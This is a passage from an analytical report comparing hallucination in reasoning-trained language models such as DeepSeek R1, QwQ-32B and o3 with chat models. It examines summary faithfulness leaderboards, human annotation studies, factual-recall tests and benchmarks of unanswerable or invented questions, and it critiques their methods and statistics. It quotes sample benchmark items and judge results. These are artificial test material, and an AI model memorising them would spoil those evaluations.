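| Harmful (non-benign) hallucination | 13 | 12 |

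R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and benign hallucinations account for 26 of them. The two models had nearly the same number of harmful hallucinations.

One of the articles contained little more than the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's two hosts. R1's summary called it a "South Korean" television show, which is true but not in the text. Another article reported that police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse near Ashbourne, and R1 called it a "cannabis" grow house. R1 also described the film *Rio* as "animated". In a summary of an article that gave case numbers as of 14 March for a disease it did not name, R1 added the name "COVID-19".

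Vectara sampled only articles on which HHEM passed one model's summary and flagged the other's, so R1's 46 out of 50 is not an estimate of its hallucination rate. Such articles make up at least 10.4% of the collection, the difference between the two models' rates, and at most 18.2%, the sum of those rates. Nobody checked the remaining articles, on which HHEM had either passed both summaries or flagged both.

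The sample allows a rough estimate of what makes up HHEM's gap between R1 and V3. R1's hallucination rate in the sample was 54 percentage points higher than V3's, so these articles would contribute 5.6 to 9.8 points to the human-judged gap across the whole collection. Harmful hallucinations alone would contribute only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Fifty articles is a small sample, though, and the difference of one harmful summary has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +9 summaries. Harmful hallucinations could therefore contribute as much as 3.5 points, which is still only about a third of the 10.4-point gap, or R1 could have somewhat fewer of them than V3. The untested articles could add to the difference if HHEM missed more harmful hallucinations in one model's summaries than in the other's.

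### Whether HHEM agrees best with people

Vectara used the same annotations to compare HHEM with an unnamed LLM judge. Vectara gave the judge three prompts: a plain question, the FACTS prompt with step-by-step reasoning, and a version of the FACTS prompt that made it go through the summary sentence by sentence. The last two rows of this table show how often a rule that always gives the same answer would have agreed with the annotators, and are not from Vectara.

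| Method | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM judge, plain question | 14% | 63% |
| LLM judge, FACTS prompt | 17% | 67% |
| LLM judge, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Always "hallucinated" | 92% | 38% |
| Always "no hallucination" | 8% | 62% |

Vectara correctly concluded that, of the methods it tried, HHEM agrees best with people. But on R1's summaries, HHEM agreed with the annotators on 44 of 50, slightly fewer than the 46 that a rule flagging every summary would have matched. On V3's, it agreed on 35 of 50, four more than a rule flagging none. A rule that flagged every R1 summary and no V3 summary would have agreed with the annotators on 77 of the 100 summaries, compared with 79 for HHEM.

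Raw agreement is a poor measure when nearly all cases in a group have the same label. The sampling also makes HHEM's errors hard to interpret. In most of these pairs, HHEM had flagged R1's summary and therefore passed V3's, so any hallucination the annotators found in V3's summary counts as a miss. HHEM might have a quite different balance of errors in a random sample of articles.

A more useful number can be recovered from the published ones. HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair, so 50 of the 100. The annotators found hallucinations in 65 and agreed with HHEM on 79. Only one combination fits: the annotators confirmed 47 of HHEM's 50 flags, and they found hallucinations in 18 of the 50 summaries it had passed. (This assumes that the agreement rates refer to these same 100 summaries. The judge's 17%, 63% and 67% can't come from one verdict on each of 50 summaries, so Vectara may have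 averaged several runs for the judge.)

This mostly settles the disagreement about R1. Nearly all of HHEM's flags were correct if any unsupported addition counts as a hallucination. With the FACTS prompt, the LLM judge agreed with the annotators on only 17% of R1's summaries, so it must have passed the great majority of the 46 that contained hallucinations. The low FACTS rates for R1 therefore seem to reflect judges that missed additions such as "South Korean". Agreement rose to 78% with a prompt that made the judge check every sentence, so an LLM judge can find these additions if told to look for them.

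Vectara also tested whether HHEM was reacting to the added words themselves by calculating how strongly each word in a summary influenced the score. The added word stood out in the *Rio*, cannabis and COVID-19 examples. Vectara selected these three examples, so they show that HHEM can detect a benign addition but not how often it does.

### FaithBench, and models that add more than others

The category "benign" comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human annotations built from the leaderboard's articles. It contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles, 750 in all. The team, mostly from Vectara, chose articles whose summaries often divided automatic detectors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked individual phrases and put each into one of three categories.

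- *Unwanted* hallucinations contradict the source, or add something that is neither supported by it nor true. If the source says "I ate the pizza", a summary saying "I tossed away the pizza" is unwanted.
- *Benign* hallucinations are additions that a reader would accept, such as writing "Joe Biden" where the source has "President Biden".
- *Questionable* cases are ones on which people may reasonably differ, such as rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours".

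Neither DeepSeek model was among the ten, but the results show how much a comparison can depend on whether benign additions are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of summaries. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign ones, Claude's rate rose to 82.7% and Llama's to 68%, and Claude fell from joint third place to seventh. The rates are so high because the articles were chosen to be difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, so a tendency to add background can develop without reasoning training.

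Models may be more likely to add information when the source is short. Some of the ten models had higher rates of unwanted hallucination on shorter passages, and in the examples Bao and colleagues examined, the models often added information that the passage lacked. The leaderboard has many short passages. Although Vectara describes its documents as coming primarily from CNN and the Daily Mail, Bao and colleagues trace 37% of them to FEVER and VitaminC, two collections made for fact-checking research. A passage that gives only a television program's title and hosts leaves little to summarize. R1's gap might be smaller on ordinary news articles.

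Disagreement among the annotators also shows how difficult the judgment is. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. After a round of discussion, it was 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from fully consistent summaries, and as low as 0.58 when gray areas were included. Before the discussion, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Vectara used similar categories in its check of R1 and V3 but reported no agreement figure, so the split into 33 benign and 13 harmful is less certain than the total of 46.

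Automatic detectors did badly on FaithBench. With benign additions counted as acceptable, the commercial HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55%, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4o with a FACTS prompt had 52%. The best method, which splits a summary into separate claims before checking them, reached 62%. Most detectors erred most often by passing summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination. The FACTS judges probably missed many of the harmful hallucinations as well as the benign ones, which is a reason not to treat their rates for R1 and V3 as a count of harmful hallucinations alone.

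### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on both HHEM and ordinary LLM judges with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a new summary, it is given several other models' summaries of the same article, with the phrases that people marked as hallucinated, the categories they chose and the relevant parts of the source. These examples show where models tend to go wrong with that article, but the method only works for articles that people have already annotated.

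To test FaithJudge on FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues hid the annotations for one summary at a time and gave the judge the annotations for the other nine. With o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the same model using a FACTS prompt without examples. These figures exclude summaries with benign or questionable labels. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases, so its rates mostly, but not exclusively, reflect unwanted hallucinations.

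FaithJudge can also flag small changes in wording. Tamber and colleagues give the example of a Grok 3 summary about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The source called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary left out "reportedly". They consider this a small but critical error because they know of too little evidence that the chemical causes cancer. FaithJudge also flagged "no casualties or leaks" where the source had said there were no reports of any.

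Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) applies the method to 46 models and model settings. It combines 72 FaithBench articles with three sets of tasks from RAGTruth, a collection also annotated by people. The RAGTruth tasks are summarizing, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing a business from structured data. The July 2025 table includes one pair of models documented as sharing a base, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the final QwQ-32B of March 2025.

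| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 26 of 72 (36%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| RAGTruth summaries | 20 of 150 (13%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Answers from passages | 9 of 139 (6%) | 9 of 139 (6%) |
| Descriptions from data | 43 of 150 (29%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| All tasks | 98 of 511 (19.2%) | 126 of 511 (24.7%) |

QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, did worse overall by 5.5 points, or about two standard errors. The whole difference comes from summaries, where its rate was 36% compared with 21% for the chat model, a gap of nearly four standard errors. The two models were equal on answers, and QwQ-32B did slightly better on descriptions, though by less than one standard error. If reasoning training had made the model generally less faithful to its sources, it should have done at least somewhat worse on those two tasks as well.

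The table omits DeepSeek's original R1 and all the V3 releases. The updated reasoning model, R1-0528, ranks fourth with a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. HHEM had ranked the two in the opposite order, with 7.7% for R1-0528 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. On the FaithBench articles alone, which come from Vectara's original leaderboard, FaithJudge flagged 15 of R1-0528's 72 summaries and 29 of GPT-4o's, so the additional tasks don't explain the reversal.

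### QwQ-32B-Preview's long outputs

HHEM's largest gap between a reasoning model and the chat model trained from the same base was for the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview, which had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The chat model's outputs averaged 67.9 words. The preview's averaged 201.5, which is very long for a concise summary when the median source document has about 217 words.

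The preview's outputs may have included some of its reasoning. Vectara obtained R1's summaries through DeepSeek's own interface, which returns the chain of thought separately from the answer. It ran the preview from a downloaded copy, which requires the tester to separate the reasoning from the summary. In its description of the test, Vectara names the copy it used but doesn't mention removing any reasoning. HHEM may therefore have scored some reasoning as if it were summary, or the preview may just have written long summaries. Vectara has published the outputs, so reading them should show which happened, but for now the 16.1% is not a reliable measure of how faithful the preview's summaries are.

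Length could account for much of the gap in either case. If errors are spread evenly through a text, the rates correspond to about 0.09 unsupported statements per 100 words for the preview and 0.04 for the chat model from the same base, which lowers the ratio from more than five to about two. This explanation doesn't fit R1, because its summaries were shorter than V3's.

The FaithJudge result for the final QwQ-32B is better evidence that Qwen's reasoning models summarize less faithfully, since it doesn't involve the preview. But the FaithJudge table doesn't list output lengths, so longer summaries may have contributed to that gap too.

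### Whether a true addition should count

Vectara calls R1's behavior "overhelping". In the 50 pairs, almost all of the extra unsupported statements R1 made compared with V3 were true or reasonable. This is better evidence that R1 was worse at following an instruction than that rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to guess with confidence, because a model that guessed more should produce more false statements.

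Adding "South Korean" still broke the leaderboard prompt's instruction to stick to what the passage provided. People who ask for a summary of a contract or a medical record often need to know what that document says, and they can't tell which details came from elsewhere without reading it themselves. An addition can also be true in general but wrong about the document. Bao and colleagues give the example of a model that calls water odorless when summarizing a passage that says water has a smell.

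Whether an addition is benign also depends on whether the model's training data covered the subject. *Weekly Idol*, *Rio* and the pandemic are well documented publicly, so the details R1 added about them were likely to be correct. Adding details could be more dangerous in summaries of a company's internal reports or a patient's notes, where a plausible addition may be false. R1 might also add less when its training data covered less of the subject, and these tests can't show which effect is stronger. Even the cannabis example is less benign than it looks, because the source reports an arrest without naming a drug, and a newspaper editor might well object to a summary that names one.

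The human check doesn't support what most readers would infer from R1's headline rate of 14.3%, that one in seven of its summaries makes false claims. Many users would welcome being told that a program is South Korean, and Bao and colleagues themselves say that users often value the knowledge a model contributes. The 13 and 12 harmful cases are more relevant to someone who wants to know how often a summary will mislead them, and they show no clear difference between R1 and V3.

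The two counts measure different things, and a single hallucination rate doesn't show which one was measured. The gap in HHEM's results is good evidence that the original R1 added more outside material than V3 did. Vectara's later prompt makes clear that such additions are violations, since it explicitly forbids inference and internal knowledge. But neither the FACTS judges nor the annotators found anything close to a fourfold difference in harmful errors.

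## Tests of factual recall and of questions that have no answer

R1 added more outside material than V3 when summarizing, but it does better than V3 on factual questions that must be answered from memory. This doesn't show whether R1 makes up less, because the usual score is the share of correct answers, which is the same whether a model admits ignorance or invents an answer. Some researchers therefore use questions that have no answer, where the right response is to decline.

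### Recall before and after reasoning training

Yao and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models on two collections of short factual questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which its makers selected to be hard for GPT-4. The part of TriviaQA used in the study has 17,944 easier questions. TriviaQA normally supplies a Wikipedia excerpt with each question, but they left it out so that the models had to rely on memory. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

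Each cell below gives the accuracy of the comparison model first, then that of the reasoning model.

| Reasoning training | Comparison model / reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% / 28.5% | 76.8% / 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 5.8% / 6.7% | 61.1% / 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B / GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% / 4.5% | 48.2% / 50.6% |
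| | GLM-4-32B-Base / GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% / 9.0% | 68.1% / 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base / MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% / 1.8% | 45.4% / 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B / DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% / 5.9% | 54.5% / 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B / DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 5.9% | 64.1% / 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only (distillation) | Qwen2.5-14B / R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% / 5.2% | 64.3% / 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 7.4% | 64.1% / 63.0% |
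| | Llama 3.1 8B / R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% / 3.9% | 63.2% / 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B / R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% / 16.9% | 74.1% / 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base / Qwen3-14B | 7.8% / 5.2% | 60.6% / 62.3% |

The four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests. The models with reinforcement learning alone all lost accuracy on TriviaQA, by 6 to 30 points, and only DeepMath-Zero improved on SimpleQA. The distilled models, which learned by imitating a stronger model's written-out reasoning, all did worse on the average of the two tests, with losses ranging from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for the distilled Llama 3.1 8B.

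R1's gains of 4.7 and 2.2 points are each about five standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. DeepSeek had also reported an improvement on SimpleQA. The other three SimpleQA gains in R1's group are a point or less, and those of Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B could be due to chance. On TriviaQA, all four gains are at least four standard errors.

DeepSeek's R1 answers more factual questions correctly than V3, but its summaries had a much higher hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard. These results are compatible because most of the extra details R1 added in the human-checked summaries were true or reasonable, and a model that retrieves facts more readily has more true details to add.

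The comparison between types of training is weaker than the one between R1 and V3, because the comparison models differ too. In the group with both kinds of training, three of the four comparison models were chat models or a chat mode, while Yao and colleagues list all those in the other two groups as base models. A chat model may decline a question on which a base model would guess, so it can score lower on accuracy even if it knows as much. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B had both kinds of training and was compared with a base model. It still gained, but by only 0.6 points on SimpleQA.

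Two of the three models trained by reinforcement learning alone also have only 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as R1. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which also had no fine-tuning, would have allowed a closer comparison, but it is not among the twelve models.

The prompts may also have favored some models. To make the comparison fair, Yao and colleagues gave the chat and reasoning models the same three worked examples as the base models. Such examples make R1 perform worse, so they are unlikely to have produced its gain and may have reduced it. If other reasoning models share this weakness, the examples could also have exaggerated their losses.

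### Wrong answers, abstentions and endless loops

The judge's instructions allowed three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The published tables contain only the share of correct answers, so they can't show how often a model gave a false answer. With C, W and A now as percentages of all questions,

change in W = −(change in C) − (change in A)

R1 answered 4.7 percentage points more of the SimpleQA questions correctly than V3 did. If both models abstained equally often, R1's share of wrong answers was 4.7 points lower than V3's. If R1 abstained on 10 points fewer of the questions, its share of wrong answers was 5.3 points higher. The published accuracies are consistent with both cases, so R1's better recall doesn't show that a user would get fewer false answers from it.

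OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more questions unattempted than its chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, according to the company's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer.

A reasoning model can also fail without either answering or abstaining. Yao and colleagues describe two such problems, which they used an LLM judge to look for in three models' wrong responses. In one, "flaw repetition", the model keeps returning to the same mistaken line of thought, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating much the same invented quotation and never answered.

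In a "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model that had to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought, while noting that it wasn't certain, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The bandleader was in fact Jelly Roll Morton, so the example's reference answer, Keppard, is wrong too.)

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
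|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuning only | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

These are percentages of wrong responses. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so repetition would account for about 9.6% of all questions and mismatches for 2.8%. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these correctly, they would explain only 12.5 points of its 20.1-point loss. At least 7.6 points must come from something else, such as more ordinary wrong answers or more abstentions.

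The differences between training types in this table are hard to interpret because the model with both kinds of training is more than four times the size of the other two. The study is also inconsistent about the size of the distilled model, which is 32 billion parameters in the text but 7 billion in the table.

Lower accuracy might also come from forgetting, if training on mathematics overwrites facts. Yao and colleagues measured how far each model's parameters had moved from those of its base model. DeepMath-Zero's had moved least. GLM-4-Z1-32B's had moved almost 300 times as far on average, yet its accuracy rose, so the size of the change doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. A small change could still do damage if it affected how the model retrieves facts, and an average over all parameters wouldn't reveal that.

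### Confidence

If outcome rewards teach confident guessing, a model's confidence should become a worse guide to whether it is right. Yao and colleagues tested this by having a model answer each TriviaQA question ten times. They took the most common answer and used the share of responses that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which in its usual form sorts questions into groups by confidence:

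expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of questions in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a model gave the same answer to each question in a group 90% of the time but was right on only 70% of the questions, the error for that group would be 0.2.

| Comparison model / reasoning model | Training | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base / GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 0.146 / 0.120 |
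| Qwen2.5-7B / DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 / 0.156 |
| Qwen2.5-14B / R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.112 / 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base / Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.110 / 0.183 |

Calibration follows the same pattern as accuracy, improving in the model with both kinds of training and worsening in the others. But only one model had both kinds, and it was not R1. Calibration worsened most in Qwen3-14B, which Yao and colleagues class as having no reinforcement learning of its own, so outcome rewards can't be the direct cause there. Calibration error also doesn't show direction, so it can't distinguish a model that has become overconfident from one that has become too inconsistent.

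Yao and colleagues argued that some reasoning models lose information about their own uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations after the question, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The published table of probe accuracies almost certainly contains the wrong numbers. Nine of the ten are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies in the main results, including 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. That model gets 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted a wrong answer would be right about 84.5% of the time. Unless a corrected table shows that the information is lost, the probe results don't support the claim.

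### OpenAI's o3 on questions about people

OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini brought the subject to wide attention. It compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. TechCrunch first reported the figures, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*.

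The system card does not precisely define the hallucination rate, which appears to be a share of all questions. Correct answers and hallucinations add up to less than 100% for most of the models, and abstentions would account for the remainder. The last two columns of this table are based on that assumption.

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained (implied) | Wrong / (wrong + abstained) |
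|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 recalls more facts than o1 but abstains far less often. The share of questions it attempted was 29 percentage points higher, with correct answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. OpenAI similarly said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong, but that it needed more research to find the cause. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's smaller size and more limited knowledge.

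The same shift is smaller on SimpleQA because o1 already attempted nearly every question. How often a model abstains evidently depends on the type of question, so a single rate from either test would misrepresent it. The newer AA-Omniscience benchmark also uses the fraction in the last column.

These figures are weak evidence of how reasoning models compare with chat models, because all three are from reasoning models and OpenAI has not said whether those models share a base. Willison (2025), a developer and blogger, could find no further details of PersonQA from OpenAI and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. Still, the change from o1 to o3 is what one would expect if further training had reduced abstention. The system card doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

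### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention directly, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some ask about the unknown, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise ("When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?"), depend on opinion, concern recent events, or lack essential information. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the incomplete questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and keeping only the final question.

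They count as abstention any response that avoids a direct answer because of a problem with the question. The model may say that it doesn't know, ask for clarification, or point out the false premise. Their main measure is

abstention recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstained / all unanswerable questions

A model that declined to answer every question would score 100%, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked how often abstentions were appropriate. For most models, nearly all were. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample.

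| Chat model / reasoning model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct / R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% / 81% | 66% / 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / s1.1-32B | 75% / 80% | 71% / 43% |
| GPT-4o / o1 (shared base unconfirmed) | 75% / 80% | 69% / 66% |

In the first two pairs, the reasoning model's recall is 20 and 28 percentage points lower than the chat model's. The 24% decline that Kirichenko and colleagues highlight is the average of these two differences, so it is also in percentage points. Relative to the chat models' recall, the declines are 30% and 39%. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 is much smaller.

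In each of the first two pairs, the reasoning model was fine-tuned from the chat model, so the comparison controls for more than it would if the two only shared a base. Neither reasoning model had reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning. R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned by imitating R1's output, and s1.1 learned from examples of long reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers bias models toward definite responses, but such rewards could have affected these two models only through the examples they imitated.

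On SimpleQA, the distilled Llama's accuracy was five points lower than that of Llama 3.3 70B. If it also abstained less there, its share of wrong answers was more than five points higher. The two kinds of evidence are consistent for this model, unlike for R1.

The testing procedure probably made abstention harder for s1.1. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning after 4,096 tokens and added the words "Final Answer:" to make it finish. One of their examples is a question about how fast a ladder slides down a wall, with the ladder's length and all other background removed. The missing length came up repeatedly in s1.1's reasoning, which went through several guesses and was still working through the options when it was cut off. The model then gave one of the multiple-choice answers. A prompt for a final answer leaves little room to point out missing information, so some of the 28-point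 decline may come from that prompt and not from the training.

Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when the judge could read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, although the models often still finished with a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on unsolvable problems, also reports that reasoning models show an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. If so, the models fail partly because they don't act on their doubts, and better instructions may help. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a system prompt that described when to abstain did raise abstention in both chat and reasoning models.

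The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence about outcome rewards. Their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and both versions below started from a Llama 3.1 base model.

| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | 51% | 66% |

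The last stage reduced abstention recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Accuracy rose by a point in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger. The declines in abstention recall support the suspicion about outcome rewards, but they are much smaller than the 20- and 28-point declines in the models trained by imitation. Tülu's developers did not use this stage to teach long chains of thought, so heavier training like R1's might have a larger effect. In some training runs covered later, abstention fell much more after reinforcement learning.

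AbstentionBench also counts failures to abstain that aren't hallucinations. A model that names one person as the most innovative living inventor fails to abstain, but it has expressed an opinion and may not have invented a fact. A model that adds a made-up ladder length has more clearly hallucinated. The average over all 20 datasets includes both kinds of failure.

### Things that don't exist

A question about something that doesn't exist leaves less room for dispute. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 plausible names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real ones. They kept only names with no exact match in text totaling more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

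The hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and a check against four human annotators supported its use. Jung and Gonen ran their reasoning models on two smaller sets, one of 1,060 invented terms and one of 1,200 invented entities such as events and creative works. The figures below are for the invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place |
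|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

The distilled R1 model is good at identifying made-up terms when asked whether they exist. When a question assumes that a made-up term is real, the model usually answers as if it were. It can identify a term as made up in one conversation and define the same term in another, so its failures can't come entirely from an inability to detect made-up terms.

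Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than the other models tested. Their results can't show that reasoning training is responsible, because they include no same-base pair. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B, but the Qwen2.5 model in the test has 7 billion parameters. This size difference matters because, within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model unexpectedly had rates up to about four times those of the 14-billion one. Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, had the highest rates in the table.

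The rates for reasoning models also leave out responses that never reached a final answer. This matters little for the distilled R1 model, which finished at least 92% of its responses in every category. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, finished answering only 25% of the questions about place at medium effort. It hallucinated in 44% of those answers, or about 11% of all the questions. If it had finished the rest and hallucinated in all of them, the overall rate would have been 86%. Its apparent improvement from low to medium effort may therefore be real, or it may reflect which responses the model finished.

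The "invented" label is debatable for one of the terms, "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor might reasonably take to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false information about something related. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly said that there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash" but then described a different incident that Jung and Gonen marked as invented.

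### Answers missing from a document

A public confabulation leaderboard tests the full R1 and V3 on questions about supplied articles that were too recent to be in the models' training data. The main test has 201 misleading questions that the articles don't answer. A person checked each question. The leaderboard's developer kept only questions on which at least one model had invented an answer, so the rates are high by design.

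A second set of 2,612 questions does have answers in the articles. It measures how often a model wrongly declines to answer, so a model can't do well overall just by refusing. All the models ran at a temperature of 0 where possible.

| Chat model / reasoning model | Invented an answer | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| V3 / R1 | 24.3% / 17.3% | 14.2% / 8.0% |
| V3-0324 / R1-0528 | 39.1% / 12.9% | 13.2% / 16.2% |
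| GPT-4o (August 2024) / o1 | 22.3% / 10.9% | 8.4% / 12.6% |

R1 invented fewer answers than V3 and wrongly declined fewer questions. The first difference is only 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but the second is about seven. R1 was thus clearly more likely to answer when the article contained the answer, with no sign that it was also more likely to answer when the answer was missing. A general tendency to guess would have made it answer more often in both cases.

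The gap is much larger between the updated DeepSeek models, which are probably the second same-base pair, at 26 points or about six standard errors. R1-0528 also declined slightly more of the answerable questions, but that 3-point difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. The leaderboard lists Qwen's final QwQ-32B at 25.2% but does not include Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for comparison.

OpenAI's o3 was less cautious than the older o1 on this test, as it was on PersonQA, the company's private set of questions about people. At its high reasoning setting, o3 invented answers to 24.8% of the misleading questions and declined 4.0% of the answerable ones, compared with 10.9% and 12.6% for o1.

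### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the models tested. The models with large declines on AbstentionBench learned to reason by imitation, as did the distilled R1 model in PhantomBench. The favorable results on recall and on missing answers are for the full R1. Yao and colleagues found the same division when they gave both kinds of model the same recall questions. None of these studies ran R1 and V3 on AbstentionBench or PhantomBench, so the results from those two benchmarks don't contradict R1's better performance elsewhere.

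Imitation could reduce abstention because R1's reasoning examples included only correct solutions, which all end with an answer. A model trained to imitate thousands of them gets few examples of stopping to report that a problem has no answer. The full R1 also learned from such examples, but its training continued with reinforcement learning, partly on preference rewards. Preference training raised abstention in Tülu 3, so it may also have offset some of the loss in R1.

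The tasks also differ. A model can find that an article doesn't answer a question by searching the text, and it can use a long chain of thought to check. It can recognize that a festival doesn't exist only by noticing that it remembers nothing about the festival, which is harder to verify by thinking longer. Mathematics problems with missing information are difficult in another way because they closely resemble the solvable problems used in reasoning training.

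R1's results on supplied documents show how much the task can affect a comparison of the same two models. In summaries, a true detail that the model adds from memory counts as a hallucination. On the confabulation leaderboard, it counts only if the model uses it to answer a question that the article doesn't answer. R1 could therefore add "South Korean" to a summary and still decline to answer questions that an article doesn't answer.

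The scoring method can change which model looks better. Abstaining on a SimpleQA question never raises accuracy, and it lowers accuracy when the model would otherwise have guessed correctly. On AbstentionBench and PhantomBench, abstaining more often improves the main score. A reasoning model that had become more willing to answer could therefore look better on SimpleQA and worse on the other two without any change in its factual knowledge. Counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions from R1 and V3 on the same questions would show whether this had happened, but the published SimpleQA comparison reports only correct answers.

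## The same model with thinking switched on and off

R1 and V3 are separate models, but many newer models can answer with or without thinking first. Users can turn thinking on or off in Qwen3-32B, and other models have an effort setting that controls how much they think. Comparisons are therefore now usually between two settings of one model. Both settings use the same weights, the parameters that training adjusts, so a difference in hallucination rate comes from the thinking.

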